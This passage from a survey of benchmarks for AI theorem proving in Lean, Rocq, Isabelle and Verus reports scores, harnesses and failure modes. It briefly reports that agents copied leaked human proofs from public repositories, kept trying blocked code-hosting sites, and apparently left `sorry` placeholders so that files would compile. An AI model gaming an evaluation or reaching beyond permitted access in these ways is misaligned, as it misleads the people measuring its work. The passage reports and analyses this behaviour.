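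Miranda and colleagues conclude from the low match scores that stating the right theorems is at least as serious a bottleneck as proving them. This sits oddly with CLEVER, where Claude Code wrote a valid specification for nearly every problem. The tasks differ, since a CLEVER problem fixes the function's type and asks for one specification, while a VeriBench file needs a whole set of theorems. But there are also reasons to doubt the match score:

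- Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigns it, and nobody has compared that judge directly with human raters. A different model, following a similar rubric, had a correlation of 0.61 with human scores. The conference abstract's figure of 0.70 comes from an older scorer that the researchers can no longer rerun.
- It barely separates the systems. Codex, Claude Code and the single call all score about 0.10, and the highest score belongs to Gemini 3 Flash, most of whose files did not compile.
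- It rates equivalence with the reference theorems, so an agent that states different but equally good theorems may lose marks, as on CLEVER.
- Only 57% of the reference theorems have complete proofs, although the launch page says that curators checked them all. Some of the unproved ones could be false.

The low proof scores also result partly from the rules. VeriBench lets agents leave `sorry` in their files, while CLEVER counts that as a failure. GPT-5.4 in Codex proved only 24% of its own theorems on VeriBench. In Sosso and colleagues' random sample of 16 CLEVER problems, the same model and agent wrote a specification and a proved program for 15, with a library search tool and instructions to keep working on the proof. The single call to Sonnet also supports this explanation. It had a proof score of 0.282, and 31% of its files compiled. Files that do not compile score zero for proofs,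 so it proved roughly nine tenths of the theorems in the files that did. The agents probably got every file to compile by leaving `sorry` in place of the hard proofs.

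## VeriSoftBench: proofs inside existing Lean projects

A theorem in a working verification project, unlike a VERINA or CLEVER task, usually depends on the developers' own definitions and lemmas from many other files, which a prover has to understand before using. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests provers on 500 such theorems from 23 open-source Lean projects. When it came out in February 2026, the best model proved 41% of them. By October, general coding agents were proving nearly all of a 100-task subset, but that subset is much easier than the full set.

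### Choosing the theorems

The projects include compilers, type systems, cryptographic protocols, circuits for zero-knowledge proofs, and frameworks for separation logic, which is a logic for reasoning about memory. Xin and colleagues took each theorem from a fixed version of its project and left the project's definitions unchanged. A theorem qualified if it met three conditions:

- The project already had a proof, with no gaps in it or in the lemmas it used.
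- The file still compiled with `sorry` in place of the proof.
- The theorem mentioned at least one of the project's own definitions, and Lean's standard automatic tactics could not prove it alone.

VeriSoftBench contains 500 of the qualifying theorems, sampled to vary in proof length and in the number of project facts each proof used. Four large projects supply 238 of the 500 tasks, while nine small ones supply fewer than ten each. Every theorem already has a proof, so there are none to refute, and a score is the share of theorems proved.

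### A theorem about running programs

One task, `cexec_to_reds`, concerns a small programming language. Its project gives two definitions of what it means to run a program, and the theorem connects them.

The first definition, cexec, describes a whole run at once: cexec(s, c, s′) means that command c, started in state s, finishes in state s′. The second, red, describes a single step: (c, s) → (c′, s′) means that one step changes the state from s to s′ and leaves the command c′ still to run. SKIP is the command with nothing left to do. Take the program x := 1; y := x + 1, started with both variables at 0. By the first definition, it finishes with x = 1 and y = 2. By the second, it gets there in three steps:

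(x := 1; y := x + 1, with x = 0 and y = 0)

→ (SKIP; y := x + 1, with x = 1 and y = 0)

→ (y := x + 1, with x = 1 and y = 0)

→ (SKIP, with x = 1 and y = 2)

The theorem states that single steps can reproduce every complete run. With →* for any number of steps,

if cexec(s, c, s′), then (c, s) →* (SKIP, s′)

The natural proof is by induction over the rules that define cexec. For a sequence c₁; c₂, the induction shows that c₁ on its own reaches SKIP in some state s₁, and that c₂ on its own goes from s₁ to the final state. To combine the two runs, the proof also needs to show that chains of steps can be joined end to end, which is true of any kind of step, and that c₁ takes the same steps when it is followed by c₂, which is specific to this language.

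None of this is hard for someone who knows the field, but both definitions are specific to the project. A model that has memorised Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, still has to read the language's syntax and rules and use the project's names for them.

### Curated and full context

Xin and colleagues gave the models each theorem in two settings. Both include the definitions that come before the theorem in its file and the library declarations it needs, but leave out the lemmas in that file, so a model may have to rediscover facts such as the one about c₁ and c₂.

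The curated setting adds the definitions and lemmas from other files that the human proof uses, along with any definitions those rely on. It includes the lemmas' statements but not their proofs. This is a generous hint, because nobody has such a list for a theorem that hasn't been proved yet.

The full-repository setting adds every definition and lemma statement in the project. A curated prompt averages roughly 5,000 to 6,000 tokens. The full repository averages about 45,000 tokens in 21 of the projects. In the other two it averages 2.9 million, far more than any of the models could read, so Xin and colleagues put the curated facts in first and filled the remaining space with other material. Because the prompt always contained the relevant facts, the full setting tests whether irrelevant material distracts a model. This is easier than searching a large project for the right lemma.

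### Scores and budgets

| Model | Budget per task | Curated | Full repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 attempts, up to 3 repair rounds each | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 attempts, up to 3 repair rounds each | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 attempts, up to 3 repair rounds each | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion parameters) | 8 attempts, no repair | 5.6% | 5.2% |

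The general models could submit up to 32 versions of a proof per task, while Goedel-Prover-V2 could submit only eight. An earlier version of the paper reported 0% for Goedel-Prover-V2 in the full setting, but that figure covered only the 44 tasks that fitted into its context window.

Irrelevant material in the full repository lowered Gemini's success rate by about six points. Xin and colleagues suggest that the drop is small because a full repository also contains useful patterns. For example, a theorem about 64-bit numbers in the circuit verification project closely resembles a target theorem about 32-bit numbers. The two very large projects were much harder in both settings. Gemini solved 17.6% of their tasks with curated context and 10.9% with the full repository, compared with 47.6% and 43.7% in the other 21 projects.

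In almost half of Gemini's failures, Lean's first error was an unknown name, because the model had cited a definition or lemma that does not exist. This happened about as often with curated context, where the prompt listed the facts that the human proof used. The models had no way to look up names, unlike the coding agents tested later in the year.

### Dependency depth

Xin and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the extent of a theorem's transitive dependencies, which are the definitions and lemmas it refers to, the ones those rely on, and so on. A VeriSoftBench theorem has an average of 37.9 within its own project, not counting those in the same file, compared with 3.0 for a VERINA task. A problem from PutnamBench, the competition benchmark, has none because everything it mentions comes from Lean's libraries.

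The depth of a theorem's dependencies matters more than their number. Depth is the length of the longest chain in which each item relies on the next. The VeriSoftBench project page gives a shallow and a deeper example. The first theorem states that, for vectors a, b and c with every component of c positive, a ≤ b/c exactly when a·c ≤ b. It has one dependency and a depth of 1. The second, from a project on type systems, states that renaming the variables in a type twice gives the same result as renaming them once with the two renamings combined. It has 15 dependencies and a depth of 4. The human proof has to run an induction over several kinds of type at once, because the project defines them in terms of each other. About half of the benchmark's theorems have a depth of at least 5, and about a tenth have a depth of more than 12.

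Gemini's success rate falls as depth increases:

| Depth | Curated | Full repository |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 38.0% | 32.6% |
| 4–6 | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| 7 or more | 21.1% | 15.6% |

These rates can't come from the same runs as the headline scores, because all three curated figures are below the overall 41.0% and all three full-repository figures are below 34.8%. The downward trend is more trustworthy than the exact values, since a separate analysis supports it. In the full setting, the rank correlation between depth and success is −0.36, compared with −0.25 for the length of the human proof and less than 0.19 in absolute value for the number of direct dependencies. Because some projects are both deep and hard for other reasons, Xin and colleagues also compared tasks within the same project, and the correlation shrank to −0.21. Depth therefore predicts difficulty but leaves most of the variation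 unexplained.

The proofs also differ. Xin and colleagues compared Gemini's correct proofs for VERINA and VeriSoftBench, so that differences in style between human authors would not affect the result.

| Feature of Gemini's correct proofs | VERINA | VeriSoftBench |
|---|---|---|
| Begin by unfolding a definition | 45% | 7% |
| End with `simp`, an automatic simplifier | 34% | 10% |
| Consist of a single automatic tactic | 13% | 0% |
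| Split into cases or use induction | 38% | 71% |

Part of this contrast follows from the selection rules, which excluded any theorem that a standard automatic tactic could prove, so the 0% in the third row is weak evidence about project code in general. The much higher rate of case splits and induction is more informative. It fits theorems such as `cexec_to_reds`, whose proof needs a case for each rule of a language.

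### Do mathematics provers transfer poorly?

Xin and colleagues conclude that provers tuned for Mathlib-style mathematics transfer poorly to project code. Their evidence is that Goedel-Prover-V2, which is strong on competition problems, solved only 5.6% of the VeriSoftBench tasks. In their limitations section, they name four possible causes that their test does not separate: project-specific definitions, long dependency chains, the shift away from mathematics, and the budget of eight attempts. Only the shift away from mathematics concerns the prover's mathematical training, and it overlaps with the obstacles that Li and colleagues propose to explain the same prover's weakness on single functions.

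The first two causes affect every model. GPT-5.2 had no special training in mathematical proof and had three repair rounds per attempt, but it solved only 12.6% of the tasks. It scored seven percentage points above Goedel-Prover-V2 and 28 below Gemini, so the gap among the general models was much larger than the gap between the weakest of them and the specialised prover.

The budget probably explains less. Goedel-Prover-V2 also did poorly on Li and colleagues' self-contained code tasks, even with 128 attempts at each, so more attempts on harder tasks would hardly have closed the gap with Gemini. The lack of repair may have hurt its results more. Xin and colleagues left out the repair rounds because they thought specialised provers had their own feedback loop. That is true of Aristotle, but Goedel-Prover-V2 depends on its user to run Lean and return the errors.

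The result is good evidence that Goedel-Prover-V2, used in this way, is of little help in an existing project, but it is weak evidence about small specialised provers in general, because this was the only one tested and it was trained on mathematics. Xin and colleagues did not test a small prover trained on code, such as Goedel-Code-Prover. A curated prompt would fit comfortably in such a model's context window, but a whole repository usually would not, so the model would need another tool to choose the relevant facts.

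### Aristotle and the 100-task subset

Aristotle, the other specialised system in the comparison, needs a compiled project that uses one particular version of Mathlib. Most of the 23 projects did not use that version, so Xin and colleagues adapted 100 tasks to suit it. Aristotle proved 69 of them and Gemini 3 Pro proved 65 under the same conditions. The four-task difference could easily be chance, and it combines the effects of Aristotle's training, its search and its access to the compiled project. Still, Aristotle is best known for competition mathematics, and it did at least as well on project code as the strongest general model in the test. This counts against a general rule that mathematics provers transfer poorly.

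The 65% is far above Gemini's 34.8% on the full benchmark, mostly because tasks in the subset include the earlier lemmas from the theorem's own file. Hiding them would have meant restructuring each compiled project. When Xin and colleagues tested Gemini on the same 100 tasks without those lemmas, its score fell to 41%. The lemmas account for about 24 points of the 30-point gap, and the choice of tasks accounts for the other six. For example, in the sequence case of `cexec_to_reds`, a lemma about running c₁ with c₂ waiting would leave little to do beyond joining the chains.

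The choice of tasks is also lopsided. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports that 47 of the 100 tasks come from a single project, the circuit library. None come from lean-mlir, a compiler project that supplies 59 of the full benchmark's tasks. The best model solved 6.8% of those 59 tasks with full context.

### Late-2026 models

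Logical Intelligence reported in May 2026 that its Aleph service had solved 94 of the 100 tasks. Five months later, Lwin, of Astrio Labs, ran newer general models in ordinary coding agents. Most of the runs had a nominal budget of eight attempts per task and three Lean compiler calls per attempt, close to what Xin and colleagues gave Gemini.

| System | Solved, of 100 | Solved with only the standard axioms | Cost for all 100 |
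|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | not reported | not reported |
| Aristotle | 69 | not reported | not reported |
| Aleph | 94 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 67 | 61 | $45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 93 | 82 | $69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Lwin's framework | 100 | 88 | $62 |
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | 96 | 89 | $157 |
| Fable 5 in Numina-Lean-Agent | 86 | not reported | $2,011 |
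| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 100 | 89 | $135 |

The Opus 5 run in the table used very high reasoning effort, and Lwin's other runs used low effort. At low effort, Opus 5 still solved 99 tasks for $101. None of the general models had extra training for proof, and in Codex or Claude Code they solved roughly as many tasks as Aleph or more, at a dollar or two per task.

The harness made a large difference here too. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 67 tasks in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and 93 in Codex. Lwin's framework adds a search tool that returns the statements of lemmas, a second session of the model that reviews each proof without seeing how the first one found it, and an instruction to continue if the work stops early. Together, these raised the Codex score from 93 to 100, though Lwin did not test them separately or repeat any run. Numina-Lean-Agent, the most elaborate harness, cost about thirteen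 times as much as plain Claude Code with the same model and solved ten fewer tasks, although its budget was structured differently, as one long attempt per task.

The axioms column shows a flaw in the benchmark. Twelve of the 100 tasks rest on project lemmas that use more than Lean's three standard axioms. Six of these tasks depend on trusting Lean's compiler, as `native_decide` does, and the other six can rely on lemmas that contain `sorry`, which the selection rules were supposed to exclude. An agent can therefore meet the benchmark's rule with a proof that depends on an unproved lemma. Sometimes an agent can avoid that lemma, as Opus 5 did when it solved 96 tasks in Lwin's framework with only the standard axioms.

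Leaked answers are a more serious risk for these scores. The projects are public and contain the human proofs. In some of Lwin's early runs, agents found those proofs by opening the original repository, downloading it, or searching the disk for another copy, and submitted almost identical ones. Lwin then limited the agents' network access to the model provider and blocked access to other copies. In the Numina run, the agent still tried to reach code-hosting sites 425 times, across 26 of the 86 tasks that Lwin audited, and the block stopped every attempt. Logical Intelligence has not described what Aleph could access. Blocking access also doesn't help if a model saw the proofs in training, which Xin and colleagues concede they can't rule out.

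Lwin ran only a subset of the 500 tasks. The best agents score close to the maximum on it, but it leaves out the hardest case, in which agents must work without the lemmas.

### Proving without the developers' lemmas

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VeriBase*, ran an experiment in November that comes closer to that test. They began with the 283 VeriSoftBench tasks they could port to a common version of Lean and set aside 100 at random. They then deleted most of the supporting lemmas the projects' developers had written, and ran three general models from Chinese companies in Claude Code, with 30 minutes per task. GLM 5.2 solved 84% with the original lemmas and 62% without them. This 22-point drop is close to the 24 points Gemini lost without the lemmas from the same file, although the two experiments removed different sets of lemmas.

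Zhang and colleagues also tried to replace the missing lemmas automatically. Their system, VeriBase, has an agent prove other theorems, pulls useful intermediate facts out of the proofs, restates them more generally and merges overlapping ones into a library. In one example, a fact about inserting a number into a list sorted by last digit becomes a fact about inserting anything into a list sorted by any key. VeriBase built a library of 811 theorems from the 183 VeriSoftBench tasks outside the test set for about $19. With it, GLM 5.2 solved 81%, and the average for the three models rose from 56.3% to 77.0%. The 183 tasks come from the same pool of projects as the test tasks, so the gain shows that a library built from part of a project helps with the rest of it, but not that the library would help with a new project.

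In VeriSoftBench, the prover also doesn't have to organise a project. By contrast, an agent in *Vero*, a benchmark of 43 Lean repositories, has to write both the programs and the proofs across several modules. *Vero* (2026) reports that the strongest agent met more than 80% of the individual specifications. But the agent failed to find the invariants that several parts of a repository share, build the lemma libraries that the deeper specifications need, or keep the whole repository compiling.

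## NTP4VC: proof obligations from C programs and verified algorithms

Verification tools generated the 600 theorems in NTP4VC, unlike those in VeriSoftBench, which people wrote. The theorems are proof obligations for C code, some of it from the Linux kernel, and for a collection of verified algorithms. In January 2026 Xu and colleagues reported that the best specialised prover in their test proved 3% of the obligations in Lean, while a tool with no language model proved 18% in another proof assistant. By October, frontier models with good tools were proving most of the obligations they tried.

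### How a verifier produces the obligations

Half of the obligations come from programs written for Why3, a verifier with its own programming language. The other half come from Frama-C, which reads C code with specifications in the comments and uses Why3 to prove that the code meets them.

Xu and colleagues explain the process with a binary search, which looks for a value v in a sorted array a of length n. The program keeps two positions, l and u, and the programmer supplies a loop invariant, I(l, u):

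0 ≤ l, u < n, and l ≤ i ≤ u for every position i with a[i] = v

or in words: if v is in the array at all, it lies between l and u. On each pass, the program looks at the middle position m. If a[m] is less than v, it sets l to m + 1. To find out what must be true for the invariant to survive this assignment, Why3 replaces l with m + 1 in the invariant. Treating every path through the program this way gives five claims:

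- At the start, I(0, n − 1) holds.
- If l ≤ u and a[m] < v, then I(m + 1, u) holds and the range from l to u has shrunk.
- If l ≤ u and a[m] > v, then I(l, m − 1) holds and the range has shrunk.
- If l ≤ u and a[m] = v, then m is a valid position, so the program may return it.
- If l > u, then no position holds v, so the program may report that v is missing.

When proving the last four claims, a prover may assume that I(l, u) held before the step. None of the five claims contains a loop or an assignment, so any prover for ordinary logic can work on them.

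Proving the second claim requires an intermediate fact. In the array 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 with v = 7, the first middle element is 5, so l moves to position 3, and the prover must show that no earlier position holds a 7. This follows because the array is sorted, so every element up to position m is at most a[m], which is less than v. The programmer can state this fact as an assertion in the code. The solver proves the assertion first, then uses it to prove the claim.

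C code produces much messier obligations. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification*, give an example from the Linux kernel, a function that turns a string of hexadecimal digits into bytes. It reads two characters on each pass, so the pointer src moves forward by two. One invariant is that src never falls behind its starting position, osrc. A person would write the obligation as

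if osrc ≤ src, then osrc ≤ src + 2

Frama-C's version, even after simplification for print, has nine variables, ten abbreviations and more than 30 hypotheses about character codes, the ranges of machine integers and the parts of memory the program may access. The published proof uses only one of these hypotheses, osrc ≤ src.

### Removing the hints

The source projects had already passed their verifiers, so automatic provers could prove nearly every obligation, partly thanks to hints the developers had added. Xu and colleagues deleted three kinds of hint: assertions like the one above, lemmas stated for the solver's benefit, and instructions to apply a particular lemma. They kept the loop invariants, which Why3 needs to generate the obligations. Without the hints, the obligations are still true but can be much harder to prove. On the example programs that come with Why3, its strongest automatic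 strategy, which combines five provers, proved about 99% of the obligations before the deletions and about 62% after.

Xu and colleagues extracted more than 7,500 obligations and chose 600. Of these, 300 come from eight C projects totalling 17,413 lines of code. They include 85 from Linux kernel library functions, 24 from the kernel's scheduler, and 99 from the linked-list library and memory allocator of Contiki, an operating system for embedded devices. The other 300 come from a public gallery of verified programs, covering algorithms, data structures, arithmetic and problems from verification competitions.

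Most of the chosen obligations were ones that Why3's strongest strategy had failed to prove in ten minutes on a 12-core machine. The researchers then added enough easier ones for that strategy to prove 22% of the final set, because they wanted a benchmark that was mostly unsolved but still included some obligations that existing tools could prove. The classical tools in the comparison use many of the same provers, so their scores were likely to be near 22% and are a poor guide to how many obligations such tools can prove in an ordinary project.

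The last step translated each obligation into three proof assistants, Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, using about 800 hand-written rules for each. The rules replace Why3's operations with native ones where possible, so that the result looks more like what a user of that proof assistant would write. Translation was necessary because Lean has few industrial verifiers of its own. When Xu and colleagues announced the benchmark on a Lean forum, they argued that existing Lean benchmarks ignore five decades of research on generating obligations. They also warned in the paper that a bug in Why3, Frama-C or their own rules could have made some obligations false.

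### Results in January 2026

Every model except GPT-o4-mini had eight attempts per obligation, with no error messages in between. GPT-o4-mini had one attempt because of its cost.

| System | Type | Lean | Rocq | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Think | general | 0.00% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| GPT-o4-mini (one attempt) | general | 0.50% | 0.00% | 1.17% |
| Qwen3-235B | general | 1.00% | 3.33% | 3.13% |
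| Qwen3-32B | general | 1.17% | 1.67% | 3.42% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | general | 1.67% | 3.17% | 6.25% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | specialised | 2.17% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | specialised | 3.00% | – | – |
| Minilang | specialised, with a hammer | – | – | 11.46% |
| CoqHammer | hammer | – | 5.67% | – |
| Sledgehammer | hammer | – | – | 18.00% |

In Lean, both specialised provers beat every general model, but only by a few problems. DeepSeek-V3.1 proved 10 obligations, Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 13 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 18. With a single attempt, Goedel-Prover-V2 proved three, the same number as GPT-o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1.

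The two specialised provers also worked with less information. Their prompt contained only the file with the obligation, while the prompt for the general models also included the library files that define a project's concepts, such as its model of memory. The specialised provers' lead might have been larger with the same prompt, although the extra text might also have confused models trained on short competition problems.

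The Isabelle score of 6.25% is impossible on 600 tasks, since it would equal 37.5 tasks. The language models' Isabelle scores, except GPT-o4-mini's, all fit a set of 672 tasks, so Xu and colleagues may have run these models on a different version of the benchmark.

### Hammers

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a hammer as a tool that translates a proof assistant's goal into a form that automatic provers accept and then reconstructs the result. The hammer first searches the library for lemmas likely to help and sends them with the goal. If a prover succeeds, the hammer rebuilds the proof inside the proof assistant, so the user does not have to trust the outside prover. Sledgehammer does this for Isabelle and CoqHammer for Rocq.

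Hammers had been weak on competition mathematics. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), Sledgehammer alone proved 10.4% of the miniF2F test problems, while Goedel-Prover-V2 later reached about 90% on the same benchmark. On NTP4VC, Sledgehammer outperformed the specialised provers, proving six times as large a share of the obligations in Isabelle as the best of them did in Lean. These results come from different proof assistants because Xu and colleagues tested no hammer in Lean. CoqHammer scored much lower on the same obligations in Rocq, which shows how much the proof assistant and the hammer's design matter.

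Minilang, a simplified proof language for Isabelle, combines the two approaches. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *IsaMini* and fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters to write it. The model writes an outline of intermediate claims, and an improved version of Sledgehammer tries to prove each one. On an older benchmark of Isabelle theorems, their better model proved 69.1% in one attempt with the improved Sledgehammer and 35.5% without it.

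On NTP4VC, this small model did better than any general model but worse than Sledgehammer alone, even though the system has a hammer built in. The likely reason is that a Minilang proof fails if any step in the outline fails, so a poor outline can fail on a goal that the hammer would have proved directly. Trying the shortest possible Minilang proof first, a single command that hands the whole goal to the hammer, would probably have brought Minilang at least level with Sledgehammer.

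### Failures on machine-generated formulas

Xu and colleagues found three common kinds of failure in the language models' proofs.

At least 24% of the Isabelle proofs contained syntax errors. In one such proof, about a balanced search tree, DeepSeek-V3.1 left out one closing bracket and added two extra ones elsewhere. Deleting only the last extra bracket would have let Isabelle parse the formula, but with the wrong meaning.

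More than 64% of Goedel-Prover-V2's Lean proofs contained repetitive steps that achieved nothing. The model typically gave each hypothesis a new name, one line after another, and then ran a string of automatic tactics.

At least 9% of the Isabelle proofs cited a lemma or constant that did not exist. In Rocq, GPT-o4-mini often tried to prove an entire obligation with a tactic called `why3`, which Rocq does not have.

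The figures for syntax errors and invented names are minimums because the proof assistant stops at the first error. The count of repetitive proofs is also a minimum because it includes only runs of at least three simple renamings.

The form of the obligations helps explain these failures. An average obligation has 583 basic terms, nested about 55 levels deep. To state an intermediate step, a model often has to copy part of such a formula exactly, and one misplaced bracket invalidates the proof. The generated names, such as `x_1` and `a_5`, do not indicate what the program is doing, and most of the hypotheses are irrelevant.

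In one of the repetitive proofs, Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote a comment saying that its next step depended on the definition of a memory property, then assumed the step was valid. The definition was probably in one of the library files missing from its prompt. Some of this behaviour may therefore come from missing information rather than long formulas, but Xu and colleagues did not test the two causes separately.

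The strongest evidence that the formulas hide the meaning comes from LemmaNet, the system that Zhao, Tu and colleagues built around GPT-5.2. Before attempting a proof, it reads the C source and writes its own short version of the obligation, like the one-line claim about src. It then proposes lemmas that connect this version to Frama-C's formula. Only a proof of Frama-C's formula counts, so a mistake in the short version cannot lead to a false result. On the 300 C obligations in Rocq, with ten minutes or 100 steps each, the results were:

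- LemmaNet: 66 proved
- LemmaNet without the short version: 48
- AutoRocq, the agent on which LemmaNet is based: 40
- CoqHammer: 38

The short version therefore added 18 proofs, though LemmaNet still failed on more than three quarters of the obligations. CoqHammer proved more obligations here than the 34 that Xu and colleagues recorded on all 600, so a hammer's score also depends on how testers run it.

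### Why hammers did best on C code

The hammers' advantage was much larger on C code than on the verified algorithms. In the table, an obligation counts as proved if any tool in the group proved it.

| Tools | Algorithms (300) | C code (300) |
|---|---|---|
| Why3's strongest strategy | 59 | 73 |
| Hammers | 32 | 82 |
| Language models | 18 | 16 |

Xu and colleagues think this is because developers have tuned automatic provers for industrial verification, while the algorithms involve a wider search. The C obligations are also simpler in form. Almost all of them use Frama-C's model of memory, and obligations that use it average 357 terms and about five quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists"). By subtraction, the others average roughly 800 terms and 16 quantifiers. Quantifiers are difficult for SMT solvers, which have to guess useful values to substitute. The solvers cope with long lists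 of irrelevant facts about number ranges much better than language models do.

This cannot be the whole explanation, since Why3's strategy did nearly as well on the algorithms as on the C code. Those two rates are close because the selection process aimed for similar rates in every category. But the hammers proved far fewer of the algorithm obligations than Why3 did, even though they use many of the same provers. Why3's strategy also applies its own heuristics, and the translation to a proof assistant may have made some goals harder for the provers.

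The language models' row is less reliable than the others. The models together proved 34 obligations in this row, but DeepSeek-V3.1's 6.25% in Isabelle alone would be more than that. The breakdown must leave out some runs, so it probably understates what the models could prove.

In this breakdown, 27 obligations were proved by both hammers and language models, 87 only by a hammer and seven only by a language model. Xu and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary, but adding every language model to the hammers would have raised the total only from 114 to 121.

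A comparison of neural systems alone would have put DeepSeek-Prover-V2 first in Lean and suggested that specialised training was the best available approach, even though an existing tool with no language model did far better in Isabelle. A benchmark of program proofs needs a classical baseline to show whether a model adds anything to the tools that verification engineers already have.

### Frontier models with tools

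In October 2026 Yao and colleagues tested the three general models from their AlgoVeri test on the first 300 NTP4VC tasks alphabetically, again in Lean. They ran each model in its developer's own coding agent and in CoCo-Prover, a system designed to reduce the cost of proofs. CoCo-Prover records open goals and the lemmas they depend on. For each group of goals, a router model chooses one of four actions: run automatic tactics with no model call, write a proof, propose a lemma that several goals can share, or review a failed attempt and go back to an earlier point.

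| Model | Own coding agent | CoCo-Prover | CoCo-Prover's cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.3% | 89.3% | $0.90 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7% | 94.7% | $2.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.0% | 95.0% | $0.41 |

The costs exclude failed tasks. Even the weakest result, DeepSeek's 39%, is about twice Sledgehammer's score, although the 300 tasks are not a random sample. In the same month, Ganguly and colleagues reported that EasyProver resolved 597 of the 600 tasks, nine of them by refutation.

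Memorised proofs are unlikely to explain much of this. Why3 records which provers succeeded but not their proofs, and its provers failed on most of these obligations without the hints. Most of the obligations therefore probably had no published proof for a model to learn from before the benchmark came out.

Xu and colleagues concluded that neural provers trail classical methods. That was true of the systems they tested, which wrote each proof without seeing an error message, but it is therefore out of date for frontier models with tools. The tests don't show how much of the change came from better models and how much from better tools, because nobody reran the January models with the October tools. DeepSeek's rise from 39% to 95% with the same model suggests that the tools matter a great deal.

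Hammers and solvers remain useful because they need little compute. Xu and colleagues ran theirs on a desktop computer, and Why3's provers handled about 62% of the bundled examples without hints. In a project with thousands of obligations, it makes sense to run them first and use a frontier model only on what is left.

It is less clear how well small specialised provers handle these obligations. Neither October study ran one on NTP4VC, and Yao and colleagues excluded Goedel-Code-Prover because they considered it designed for a different setting. Its method of splitting goals and testing lemmas might suit long obligations, but the only scores for small provers in these studies are from January, when the provers had no feedback.

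## Small models trained for Dafny and Verus

On NTP4VC, models often failed because they had to copy long machine-generated formulas exactly. A model working in Dafny or Verus never has to write those formulas, only the annotations. This should suit a small model, because the solver does the arithmetic and case analysis that make Lean proofs long. The verifier also checks every attempt, so a developer can train on millions of attempts without human labels.

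The main obstacle is a shortage of training examples. Di, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, count only eight open-source systems with Verus proofs, totalling less than 200,000 lines.

### VeruSyn's synthetic programs

Di and colleagues had a model write the missing examples. Their pipeline, VeruSyn, produced 6.9 million Rust programs, each with a specification and a proof that Verus accepts. Earlier collections were far smaller because their makers added proofs to programs that already existed. SAFE, for example, has about 10,000 verified programs. They regularly use only four of the 20 Verus features that Di and colleagues tracked, while proofs of real systems regularly use 16.

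VeruSyn started from Llama-3.3-70B, an open general model, which Di and colleagues fine-tuned on SAFE. The model then generated programs in two ways:

- In self-synthesis, the model invented its own programs. During fine-tuning, every prompt had ended with an unproved program, and the model had learned to reply with the proved version. The researchers now left the program off the end of the prompt, so the model continued the text by writing a program and then proving it.
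- In tutorial-based synthesis, Verus experts wrote close to 1,000 short programs, each illustrating one point from the Verus tutorial. The model wrote thousands of variations on each.

The researchers removed duplicates, ran Verus on the rest and let the model try once to repair each failure. They then fine-tuned the generator on the programs that passed and repeated the process. Over the two rounds, the models wrote 43.2 million programs, of which 14.7 million were distinct and 7.7 million passed Verus. Some of those failed under a newer version of Verus, leaving 6.9 million.

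A model can learn the language and simple proofs from these programs, but few of them resemble the code in a large system. Di and colleagues therefore added 4,557 examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they ran as a coding agent on 2,000 of the synthetic programs and 289 tasks from three real systems. Whenever the agent succeeded, they kept a record of its reasoning, its edits and the error messages it received. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, first on the synthetic programs and then on these records.

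One test task shows how much the solver contributes. It comes from IronKV, a verified key-value store, and concerns a function that removes the element at position i from a sorted list without duplicates. The hardest postcondition states that the elements left in the list are the old set minus the removed one. The developers proved this by taking an arbitrary element of one set and finding it in the other. The fine-tuned model's proof consists of two assertions about positions:

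- for every j < i, new[j] = old[j]
- for every j > i in the old list, new[j − 1] = old[j]

The solver works out the claim about sets from these.

### Accuracy at 1 and at 100 samples

Di and colleagues tested the model on two benchmarks. VerusBench has 150 small algorithmic programs, such as binary search, that average 32 lines. VeruSAGE-Bench has tasks from verified systems, in files that average 947 lines. The researchers used 560 of its tasks, from six systems including an operating system, a memory allocator and a Kubernetes controller, and left out the three systems that had supplied training data.

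Accuracy at 1 and accuracy at 100 mean the same as pass@1 and pass@100. In the debugging columns, a model that failed all 100 attempts on a task got up to 500 more, starting from its most promising failures and Verus's error messages.

| Model | VerusBench, 1 | VerusBench, 100 | VerusBench, debugging | Systems, 1 | Systems, 100 | Systems, debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B before training | 0% | 3% | 14% | 1% | 10% | 19% |
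| Synthetic programs only | 57% | 79% | 84% | 3% | 15% | 20% |
| Agent records only | 18% | 47% | 58% | 9% | 35% | 41% |
| Full VeruSyn training | 18% | 75% | 83% | 7% | 39% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 10% | 17% | 1% | 15% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 72% | 76% | 26% | 46% | 54% |

With 100 samples, the fully trained model beats Sonnet 4.5 on VerusBench by 75% to 72%, a difference of four or five programs. With one sample, it loses by 18% to 46%. The small model can prove about as many of the small programs as Sonnet, but it needs many more tries, and accuracy at 100 gives nearly full credit for programs it proves only occasionally. On system code, it trails Sonnet at every number of samples.

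Most of the 6.9 million programs added little to performance on the system tasks. When Di and colleagues trained the model on only 0.5% of them, along with all the agent records, it still proved 35% to 40% of the system tasks, about the same as with the full set. The agent records mattered much more. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with o4-mini as the agent that produced them cut accuracy at 100 on these tasks from 39% to 15%. Like Goedel-Code-Prover, the VeruSyn model got much of its skill from a frontier model.

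### Cost per proof

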